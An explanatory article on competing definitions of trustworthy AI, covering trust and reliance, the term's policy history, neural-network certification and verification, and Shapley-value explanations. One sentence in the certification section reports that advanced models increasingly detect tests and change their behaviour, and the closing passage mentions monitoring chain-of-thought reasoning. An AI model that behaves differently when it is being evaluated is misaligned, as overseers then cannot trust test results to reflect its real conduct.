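# Competing definitions of trustworthy AI

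## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence systems that people have good reason to depend on, but they disagree about what counts as a good reason. Some want a certificate and an explanation. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines require a trustworthy system to be lawful, ethical and robust. Many surveys and standards instead list properties such as safety, fairness and privacy. The phrase spread through policy documents after 2018, but its words are older, and philosophers, psychologists and engineers have used them differently.

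Trust is the attitude of depending on another party and accepting vulnerability to it. Reliance requires only acting on the expectation that something will work. Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust well placed, and a party can be trustworthy even if no one trusts it.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can occur separately, as they might for someone buying a used car. The buyer trusts a warm dealer who remembers the buyer's name, but this dealer is a fraud who has wound back the odometer. A dealer across the road is trustworthy and hides nothing, but is so curt that the buyer leaves without trusting them. The next morning, the buyer relies on an alarm clock to wake up in time to collect the car, without having formed any view of the clock's character.

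The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when things go wrong. A buyer whose clock fails is annoyed, while a buyer who discovers odometer fraud feels betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier used this to distinguish the two, since people can betray our trust but can only disappoint us when we merely rely on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is. For Baier it is the other party's goodwill, and for Russell Hardin it is the other party's own interest in keeping the relationship going. "Risk-assessment" theories require no extra factor and hold that we trust anyone we think it low-risk to rely on. Critics reply that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. Con artists are a good test of these theories because they rely on a victim's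 goodwill, often with great accuracy, without trusting the victim at all. An alarm clock has neither goodwill nor interests, which is why some philosophers conclude that people can rely on machines but never trust them.

Psychologists use less demanding definitions of trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, start from the definition that Mayer and colleagues gave for organisations, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor them. They also cite Lee and See's definition for automation, an attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Peters and Visser define reliance as the decision or action that takes the machine's advice into account. A radiologist could therefore trust a scan-reading program but never use it, or distrust it but use it daily because the hospital requires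 it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) does not separate the two in this way and defines trust as a decision or disposition to rely.

The least demanding definition of trust comes from engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out a common vocabulary for the field, defines trust as "accepted dependence", where the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. By this definition, a commuter with only one train line trusts the railway, though on Baier's account the commuter merely relies on it.

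### The property, the evidence and the appearance

A car buyer wants to know whether the dealer is honest, but can get only evidence of honesty, such as service records, and an impression. A definition of trustworthiness may likewise concern trustworthiness itself, evidence of it, or the impression of it, and authors often switch between these without saying so.

Most recent academic writers treat trustworthiness as a property of the system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires, defines actual trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party and perceived trustworthiness as the trusting party's assessment of it. The glossary in Peters and Visser has two entries for trustworthiness, the first for the property that leads someone to trust a system and the second for the property that justifies the trust. A fraudulent dealer's warmth fits the first entry but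 doesn't justify trust, so only the second can serve as a standard.

Other definitions concern evidence, or the confidence that evidence produces. The Industrial Internet Consortium's *Managing and Assessing Trustworthiness for IIoT in Practice* (2019), a white paper on connected industrial equipment, equates trustworthiness with the "degree of confidence one has" that a system will perform as expected despite disturbances, human errors, faults and attacks. Because people hold this confidence, two factories' identical controllers could differ in trustworthiness if one factory had extensive test results and the other had none. The 1999 American report *Trust in Cyberspace* contains both kinds of definition, as shown in extracts collected by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project. On its second page, trustworthiness means that a system does what is required, despite any errors and attacks,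 and does nothing else. Three hundred pages later, it means "assurance that a system deserves to be trusted".

A property that nobody can check is of little use to a regulator, but evidence can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the other party really is trustworthy. Trust in a program that has passed every test but hides a serious flaw is justified but not well-grounded. The reverse is true of trust in an untested program that happens to work. Better testing makes justified trust more likely to be well-grounded, but no finite set of tests is likely to guarantee this for a system that receives new inputs every day.

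Ordinary users can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, and they usually don't see its test records. They rely on cues, a term that *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) takes from Schlicker and Langer for any observable information about how trustworthy a system is. The accuracy of users' judgments depends on the quality of the cues and on how users interpret them. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns technology makers about prominent cues that shape people's trust without reflecting anything relevant in the model. According to *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a comparison of a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, interface design can make a system seem more or less trustworthy than its reliability warrants.

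Researchers use "calibrated trust" to mean that users' confidence matches what a system can and cannot do; *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits the term to Lee and See. Too much trust leads people to follow wrong answers, and too little leads them to ignore right ones. So when a company reports that user trust has risen, a separate measurement of the system is needed to tell whether the rise is good. Some terminology still blurs this distinction between users' trust and the system's trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists trustworthiness under "actual trust", which makes a property of the system sound like an attitude.

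### Why reliability is not enough

Most policy texts require more of a trustworthy system than reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, borrows an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It lists "valid and reliable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST draws this characteristic as the base for the others, necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness.

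The problem is the phrase "as required", which makes reliability a matter of meeting a specification. A home camera that sends every recording to its maker's advertising department, without one failure in ten years, is reliable if its maker required that. Most of the other characteristics on NIST's list, including privacy and fairness, concern what the specification ought to contain, often for the sake of people who had no hand in writing it. NIST gives examples of systems that nobody should want, such as ones that are highly secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque.

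Philosophers also rank reliability below trustworthiness, but for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He may be entirely reliable, but he is untrustworthy because he lacks the right motive, and adding duties to his contract would not give him one.

Policy texts set no condition on motive and add other requirements instead. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, interpret the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as using "correct functioning" as a stand-in for trustworthiness. On their reading, a system functions correctly as long as it keeps complying with a set of explicit requirements, including human oversight and data governance. If they are right, trustworthiness in the legal sense is reliability in meeting a much longer list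 of requirements. A philosopher who holds that machines can only be reliable and an official who insists that reliability is not enough may then disagree less than they appear to.

### Where the phrase came from

Engineers worked on these concepts first. A joint committee began work on the basic terms of fault-tolerant computing in 1980, which led to the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues. Its central term is dependability, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Reliability, meaning continuity of correct service, is one attribute of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Avižienis and colleagues compare dependability with trustworthiness and two other rival terms, and find all four "essentially equivalent" in their goals. They complain of the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts".

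On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo headed "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. Gates wanted computing to be as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone, and named availability, security and privacy as key aspects. He called trustworthiness "a much broader concept than security". He was also open about the commercial motive, writing that new features would not matter unless customers trusted the software. The Register, which thought little of Microsoft's record, suspected a "PR smokescreen". People have suspected ever since that the word "trustworthy" is used to sell things.

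"Trustworthy AI" was one of several competing terms in AI policy. In *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, a history of the term, Stix (2022) also discusses "ethical AI", "AI for good", "beneficial AI" and "responsible AI", which were all popular and open to interpretation. Then the European Commission, which had promised an ethical and legal framework in its AI strategy, set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines. The two main requirements in the group's 2018 draft were that AI should serve an "ethical purpose", which included respecting fundamental rights and applicable regulation, and that it should be technically robust and reliable. After public comment, the group published its final text in April 2019, giving lawfulness its own heading and expanding robustness to include a social aspect.

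Stix calls the core concept novel. The combination of law, ethics and engineering does seem novel, but the engineering itself seems less so. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, find that the robustness part of the guidelines aligns strongly with the older ideas of trustworthy and dependable computing.

The phrase then spread more widely than its definition. A 2019 G20 ministerial statement commended "trustworthy AI" without defining it, as did an American executive order on the use of AI in federal agencies, which had the phrase in its title. None of the American documents Stix reviewed from before the European draft contains any variant of the phrase, though Stix allows that American officials may have settled on it independently. By Stix's count, the phrase now conflates at least five meanings. Two of them require only that the people who use or encounter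 the technology see or experience it as trustworthy, a standard that a fraud could meet. Stix's example of someone widely trusted but not trustworthy is the Tinder Swindler, the subject of a 2022 Netflix documentary.

### Three families of definition

Huang and co-authors, who took aviation and car making as their models, define trustworthy AI in terms of certification and explanation. They consider a system trustworthy if its makers have shown with evidence before release that it behaves correctly, and if people can get an explanation of its behaviour while it is in use.

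The EU guidelines require a system to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. These requirements apply to the people who build, deploy and oversee the system as much as to the software.

Multi-aspect frameworks define trustworthiness by a list of properties, and the lists vary in length and content. NIST lists seven characteristics. Wing's keynote lecture *Trustworthy AI* (2024) takes six properties from trustworthy computing, adds seven for AI, and includes a final entry for "properties yet to be identified".

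The families overlap, since the guidelines contain a list of seven requirements and most lists include some form of explanation. They differ in what they treat as enough for trustworthiness, and how much that matters depends on who needs the definition. Researchers need an aim they can measure progress against, and can work with an open-ended list like Wing's. But a hospital buying diagnostic software needs clauses that a supplier either meets or fails, because it could not enforce a tender requirement that only said "trustworthy".

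Writing about the proposed AI Act, Urquhart and colleagues argue that once a statute attaches duties to trustworthiness, its meaning is no longer a matter of personal or professional opinion. They read the Act as treating trustworthiness as the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The term has no such fixed meaning in public debate. Stix pointed out in 2022 that no law governed what a company could call "trustworthy AI", and feared that the label would reassure consumers about systems that had passed no checks. A shared definition would at least give sceptical customers a standard to hold the company to.

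Three questions help in comparing the definitions: which systems qualify as trustworthy under each, who decides, and what evidence the decision rests on. Avižienis and colleagues offer an alternative test of dependability, under which a system must avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so the result depends on who decides what is acceptable. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment, and notes that a system's designer and the organisation deploying it may see the same characteristics differently. The evidence offered for trustworthiness has included mathematical proofs, auditors' signatures, developers' own checklists and surveys of satisfied users, though such surveys mainly show how a system appears.

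## Certification: evidence of correct behaviour before release

A new airliner may not carry passengers until its manufacturer has satisfied an aviation authority that it is safe. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, want a similar practice for neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of written instructions. In the survey, revised in 2020, they define trustworthiness with the formula "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation".

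The car and aircraft industries are the models for both halves of this definition. Before release, the manufacturer has to convince an authority that the product meets a set of high-level requirements. Once the product is in use, a manual describes the behaviour to expect, and investigators examine and report on anything unexpected.

The argument for the certification half has three premises: that trust in aircraft is well placed because they are certified, that people can write requirements for learned systems as they do for aircraft, and that evidence can show that a learned system meets its requirements.

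### What stands behind an aircraft certificate

Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, so they depend on the judgment of people who can. A certificate is evidence that the aircraft is safe, but that evidence can be wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings, and 346 people died. The passengers' trust was justified, because the aircraft had been certified, but it was not well-grounded, because the aircraft was unsafe.

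Flying is safe partly because checks continue after approval. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point to aviation's mandatory incident reporting and find no mature equivalent in AI. Huang and colleagues allow for such checks, since they count accident investigation as part of explanation. But certification still contributes less to aviation's safety than the formula suggests.

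Certification also depends on what engineers leave out of a system. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) report that engineers kept some ordinary features of modern programming languages out of safety-critical software, mostly because the benefit didn't justify the cost of validating them. Aviation software standards require developers to trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to code. If an authority applied this rule strictly to neural networks, it would certify none of them.

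### Requirements for learned behaviour

Vidot and colleagues summarise European aviation law as requiring that a system safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. They expect this rule to stay the same for networks that finish learning before installation. They see a problem with the standards below it, which set out how engineers can demonstrate compliance.

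One example is software that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every weather, in every light and through every slightly faulty sensor, so developers collect millions of pictures to serve as the requirement. They must then describe the conditions in which the software will operate and show that the pictures represent those conditions. They also can't trace the trained network back to its requirements, because no single number in it implements a particular requirement. A mislabelled picture can teach the network something that no one intended and no one thinks to look for.

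Other learned systems are easier to specify. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and chooses among five turn advisories. Researchers have written ten precise properties for it. Collins Aerospace has written similar properties for a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will last. They require the estimate to fall within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. The second premise therefore holds where the inputs are quantities an engineer can reason about, but it fails for a runway detector, whose inputs are pixels.

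For images, researchers settle for requiring that a network's answer stay the same when the picture barely changes, whatever the right answer is. Networks often violate even this requirement. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Huang and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small changes as an important low-level requirement for certification, and most of the mathematics in the field concerns it.

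### Proofs, tests and probabilities

Verification checks whether a stated property holds and guarantees that its answer is correct. Testing runs the system on many chosen cases and looks for failures. Testers often choose the cases by a coverage measure, such as how many of the network's internal units the cases activate. Testing takes less computation and works on very large networks, but it can't guarantee that the property holds.

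Huang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of guarantee about, for example, how far an input can move before the network changes its answer. A yes-or-no guarantee establishes whether the answer stays the same for every change up to, say, 0.1, and comes with a counterexample if it doesn't. An approximate guarantee bounds the distance from one side, for instance "at least 0.15". Some methods bound it from both sides and narrow the gap as they run. All of these require a mathematical proof. A statistical guarantee allows a stated chance of error, as in "at least 0.15, with 99.9% confidence".

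The property behind this example is local robustness, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang define as follows. A network f gives a score fᵢ to each possible label i and answers with the label that scores highest. Take an input x whose correct label is y, and let Bₚ(x, ε) be the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, where p fixes how to measure distance. The network is locally robust at x if

for every x′ in Bₚ(x, ε): argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y.

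In words, every input in the neighbourhood gets the correct label. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance.

A toy classifier shows what a proof of this looks like. It answers "yes" when the score 3a − 2b − 0.2 is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the score is 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the worst case lowers a by 0.2, which reduces the score by 0.6, and raises b by 0.2, which reduces it by another 0.4. The score can therefore fall to zero but not below it, though any larger allowance would let it become negative. This calculation covers every input within the allowed range, and there are infinitely many of them, so testing could not check them all.

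Real networks are harder to verify. Most contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input could have either sign within the neighbourhood, the verifier must consider two cases, and 30 such units give over a billion combinations. A common shortcut is to bound each unit's output with a band between two straight lines. For a unit whose input lies between −2 and 2, the band's upper edge at input 0 is 1, although the true output there is 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer. A verifier that uses only the shortcut is sound, since it never certifies a false property, but incomplete, since it sometimes returns "unknown" for a true one. The best tools start with the bands and then split the hard cases, which gives exact answers given enough time.

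Randomized smoothing gives up exactness in return for size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. Their method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on all of them and answers with the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

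can alter the smoothed answer. R is a straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The formula can be checked against the exact answer on the toy classifier. With σ = 0.25, about 86.6% of noisy copies of the point (0.6, 0.3) get a "yes", so R is 0.277. This equals the straight-line distance from the point to the line where the score is zero.

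The guarantee is statistical because the method has to estimate p from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the method can establish only that p is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. The guarantee also covers the majority vote, not the original network, so an operator who wants it must run the network many times for each answer. Even a respectable radius can be small in practice. An image for a standard classifier contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and a change of length 0.64, spread evenly over all of them, moves each by less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

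### How large a network can be verified

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN won.

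It won again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a wrong answer. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant.

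A success rate of 94% is impressive, but it depends on the questions. The competing teams vote on which sets of questions enter the main track, and the people who propose them often simplify the networks first to make verification possible. Results for the winning tool on five of the sets, from Ladner and colleagues, show how much the difficulty varies:

| What the networks do | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
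|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16 from 2014, has 138 million, and some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The competition's two transformers are some 2,000 times smaller, have two or three layers, and label about 60% of their test images correctly. The winning tool still failed on them more often than on VGG-16, because transformer operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. Today's large language models are also transformers, with billions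 of parameters.

The traffic-sign result ought to worry a car maker. Every question that the tool settled there ended in a counterexample.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255, labels 57% of a standard set of small test images correctly. The winning tool could prove the label correct and robust for 35% of the images. Across six networks of this kind, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with nearly 17 minutes allowed for each.

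Verifiers are programs too, so they can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. On the transformer questions, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, against 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but the people who set those questions had removed most of the inputs with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. A certifier would want more evidence than a tool's own report, and the organisers aim in the long term to require proofs that other software can check.

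### From one input to a whole task

Suppose a tool proves that a runway detector is robust to changes of a few brightness steps per pixel in each of 10,000 labelled pictures. Even a slight turn of the aircraft changes most pixels by more than that, so the proofs, though correct, almost certainly don't cover the pictures the aircraft's camera will take during the next landing.

A network can also be robust without being competent. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a maximal safe radius, the largest change to an input that leaves the network's answer unchanged. A network that answers "runway" to every picture has an unlimited safe radius for every input. The definition of local robustness avoids this by requiring the correct label, but then someone must supply that label for every input, which is the task the network was meant to do.

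Statistical guarantees can cover the whole task, but they are weaker. Vidot and colleagues describe bounds on the gap between a network's measured error and its true error on all data of the same kind. In the simplest case, where a trained network is tested on 10,000 new images, a standard inequality puts the true error within 2 percentage points of the measured one, with 99.9% confidence. That is precise enough for sorting a photo album but not for aircraft, which engineers design so that catastrophic failures are rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

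In *Algorithmic Perspectives on the Certification of Machine Learning*, a set of undated lecture slides that cite work from 2023, Huang describes how to calculate an overall failure rate from local results. Engineers divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate how often each cell will come up in use, multiply that by the estimated failure rate within the cell, and add up the results. For example, a runway detector might fail on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 5% in fog. If fog makes up a tenth of the images, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If fog makes up three tenths, the rate rises to 1.57%. A certificate that quotes a single failure rate is therefore valid only if each condition occurs in use about as often as the engineers estimated.

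Certification is harder for language than for images. A small change to an image rarely alters what it shows, but adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning intact. The competition's sentence questions come from a benchmark called safeNLP. To handle this problem, its designers converted each sentence and many rewordings of it into 30 numbers each, then drew the smallest box around the results. A tool then tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. One of the benchmark's two classifiers recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human.

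A proof of this kind doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it doesn't verify the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A counterexample doesn't prove that the classifier would fail in use, since the point it identifies may not correspond to any sentence. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which is sensible, but verifying the filter doesn't verify a chatbot behind it. A chatbot's answer to an open question has no single correct label, so there is no obvious property to prove.

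So the third premise is true of small components with precise requirements. For a large language model, the evidence available to a certifier today consists of tests and records of how the developer worked.

### Certificates for AI products

Several organisations offer or are developing certification for AI, and they rely mostly on that more ordinary kind of evidence. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, lists several of them, including the engineering association IEEE and the French testing laboratory LNE. Forster and colleagues have also built their own scheme with the Swiss certifier CertX. They turned 38 standards, laws and guidance documents into 139 objectives, with 260 ways to show compliance. These include documents, working procedures and technical tests, and the team identified 95 methods for the tests.

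Sixty-two of the objectives concern human oversight and two concern safety, though many of the 36 on reliability also bear on safety. Objectives on fairness and privacy are planned for later versions. One objective requires the applicant to define performance metrics, state the expected performance and justify the choice. An applicant could satisfy it with a modest target and a good justification. The certificate would then show that the product does what its maker said it would do. The home camera that consistently sends its recordings to the advertising department is reliable in the same sense. In aviation, by contrast, the authorities set the most important requirements themselves.

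Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, make an economic case for independent certification. Buyers can't tell a careful AI company from one that only claims to be careful, so they discount both companies' claims, and being careful brings no commercial advantage. Economists call this a market for lemons. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because a company that publishes its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, while a silent rival loses nothing. Investors are no better placed to judge. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that responsible AI practices made financial success more likely, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

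Unlike Huang and colleagues, they want certifiers to verify real-world outcomes, including evidence that a system does some good. A hospital would have to show what happened to patients after it introduced a diagnostic program, not just how the program scored on tests. They distrust evidence from before release because it usually concerns a model apart from its users, because it captures a single moment, and because advanced models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour. These are good reasons, but outcomes exist only after release, so regulators can't use this kind of certificate to decide whether a product should reach its first patients. It could supplement the approval that Huang and colleagues have in mind, but regulators would still need other evidence before release.

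Certification is even harder for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools and can start copies of themselves. Vidot and colleagues considered only networks that don't change after training, which suit a certificate well. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits can't keep up with agents that change from week to week. They propose continuous assurance, as in computer security. Automatic checks would test each safeguard, and the results would be combined into a continuously updated assessment of the whole organisation. This would catch a safeguard that someone had switched off. It would be less likely to catch an agent that gave bad advice while every safeguard was working, unless someone had written a check for bad advice, and writing that check raises the problem of requirements again.

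Most people will see only a certification label, whatever evidence is behind it. Scharowski and colleagues studied the effect of such labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), using 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a larger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the AI performed.

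This is evidence about perceived trustworthiness. The respondents reacted to a label and could not check the audit behind it, so an undeserved label might well have had the same effect. If the effect carries over to real purchases, it gives companies a reason to seek certification, and the less scrupulous ones a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### What the certificate covers

In the 2018 survey, certification was about correct and safe behaviour, and the technical chapters dealt largely with robustness. A lending program that behaved exactly as specified and came with a clear explanation of every decision could therefore meet the definition and still treat women worse than men or leak its customers' data.

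Huang's slides close this gap by widening the first half of the formula, so that certification can cover "safety, security, accountability, fairness, privacy, transparency, etc." The slides derive a similar list by translating the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical terms, so the law seems to have influenced the change. The lending program would now fail, but only if its certifier chose to examine fairness and privacy.

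The original definition at least implied what a certificate was for, but the wider one leaves that to whoever draws up the list of properties, which includes an "etc." Calling a system certified now conveys little unless someone adds which properties the certifier examined. Supporters of the formula therefore have to decide what belongs on the list, just as supporters of multi-aspect frameworks do. The formula is still distinctive in demanding that someone outside the company see evidence before release.

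For most of the new properties, evidence of correct behaviour will fall short of proof. Huang concedes that verification deals mostly with robustness and that no single method can certify deep learning. Accountability depends on whether a person or company answers for a network's results, so it is hardly a property of the network itself, and an auditor has to judge it from contracts and procedures.

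The formula's two halves also overlap in the slides. The slides list transparency among the properties to certify, and explanation is one of the five parts of Huang's certification framework, alongside falsification, verification, enhancement and reliability. Huang argues that a network can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, so a certifier needs correct explanations as well as correct classifications.

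## Explanation: accounts of behaviour during use

The other half of the definition is explanation, which Huang and colleagues divide into two tasks, writing the manual and investigating the unexpected. A manual gives general information before the event. For example, a driver reads that the automatic brakes work poorly in heavy rain, and slows down. An investigation examines one event after it has happened, and succeeds if engineers can then fix the fault. The 737 MAX investigations succeeded in this sense, since Boeing changed the flight-control software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one.

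Both tasks are harder for neural networks. Nobody can list the behaviour to expect from a chatbot that will answer any question. Investigators can log every number that a network computes, but they can't tell from the log which numbers mattered or what they stood for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, says regulation is needed partly because it is hard to judge whether a system unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant if no one can find out why it made its decision.

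Governments also differ on who should receive explanations. The choice matters because an auditor may want pages of statistics that would be useless to a rejected borrower. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared policy documents from five countries. Japan leaves the matter to be settled case by case. Australia names users, creators, legal representatives and the public, while British guidance includes auditors and the staff whose decisions a system supports.

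### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, who runs it, what data went into it and how it works. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the model's own workings. Explainability is how well someone can account for the model's outputs, often with a separate tool because the model is too complicated to follow.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. Anyone with some training can interpret a formula that adds up weighted figures for age, income and debts. A large neural network isn't interpretable, so its developers attach an external tool to explain it. A company could be transparent by publishing every parameter of such a network, but still no one could interpret it.

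Other authors swap the terms or draw the distinction differently. Huang and colleagues cover LIME, one of these external tools, in a chapter called "Interpretability". NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the decision means to the user. A buyer who asks for an "interpretable" credit model could therefore get a one-page formula from one supplier and a neural network with a charting tool from another.

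### Shapley values

Shapley values are a popular way to explain a single output. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the team and the model's score as the winnings.

Suppose a model scores a loan applicant 0.4 with no information, 0.6 with income alone, 0.5 with credit history alone and 0.9 with both. The two inputs together raised the score by 0.5, and the question is how to share this out. The difficulty is that income's effect depends on when it arrives. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 0.2. If it comes after credit history, it raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Shapley's solution is to average over every order of arrival:

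| Order | Gain from income | Gain from credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| History, then income | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Income contributes 0.3 and credit history 0.2, which add up to the 0.5. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

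The method has a mathematical justification. The contributions always add up to the change in score. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination get equal credit, and an input that never makes a difference gets none. Shapley proved that only this formula has these properties and also gives consistent results when two games are added together. The drawback is the amount of computation, since twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. Software therefore usually samples them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

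These numbers describe how one score differs from a starting point, so they depend on which starting point is chosen. A finished model normally needs all its inputs, so "without income" usually means averaging over other people's incomes. In a model that adds 0.01 to the score for every thousand euros of income, the same applicant's income of 40,000 euros contributes +0.1 if the comparison group earns 30,000 on average, and −0.2 if it earns 60,000.

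Averaging also hides how inputs combine. A second model might add 0.3 for this applicant's income and 0.2 for the credit history, regardless of whether it has the other input. Its Shapley values would match those in the table, but with income alone it would give a score of 0.7, where the first model gives 0.6. If the bank's cutoff were 0.65, the two models would treat an applicant with this income and no credit history differently, and the Shapley values would not show the difference.

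Shapley values describe the model's arithmetic, so they do not show whether the decision was right. They leave open whether income predicts repayment, whether the bank recorded the applicant's income accurately, and whether earning more or paying off a card would improve the applicant's score.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. A letter that attributes a refusal to low income is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the applicant's postcode decided the matter. A complete list of a network's calculations would be faithful but not plausible, because nobody could read it.

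Tools such as LIME build a simpler model that approximates the original near one case, and then explain the simpler model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation, and that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. The objection is stronger against LIME than against exact Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's own scores, but it does apply to SHAP when the software only estimates those values.

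Language models raise the problem in a new form because they produce explanations in fluent prose. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and developers increasingly monitor it for signs of trouble.

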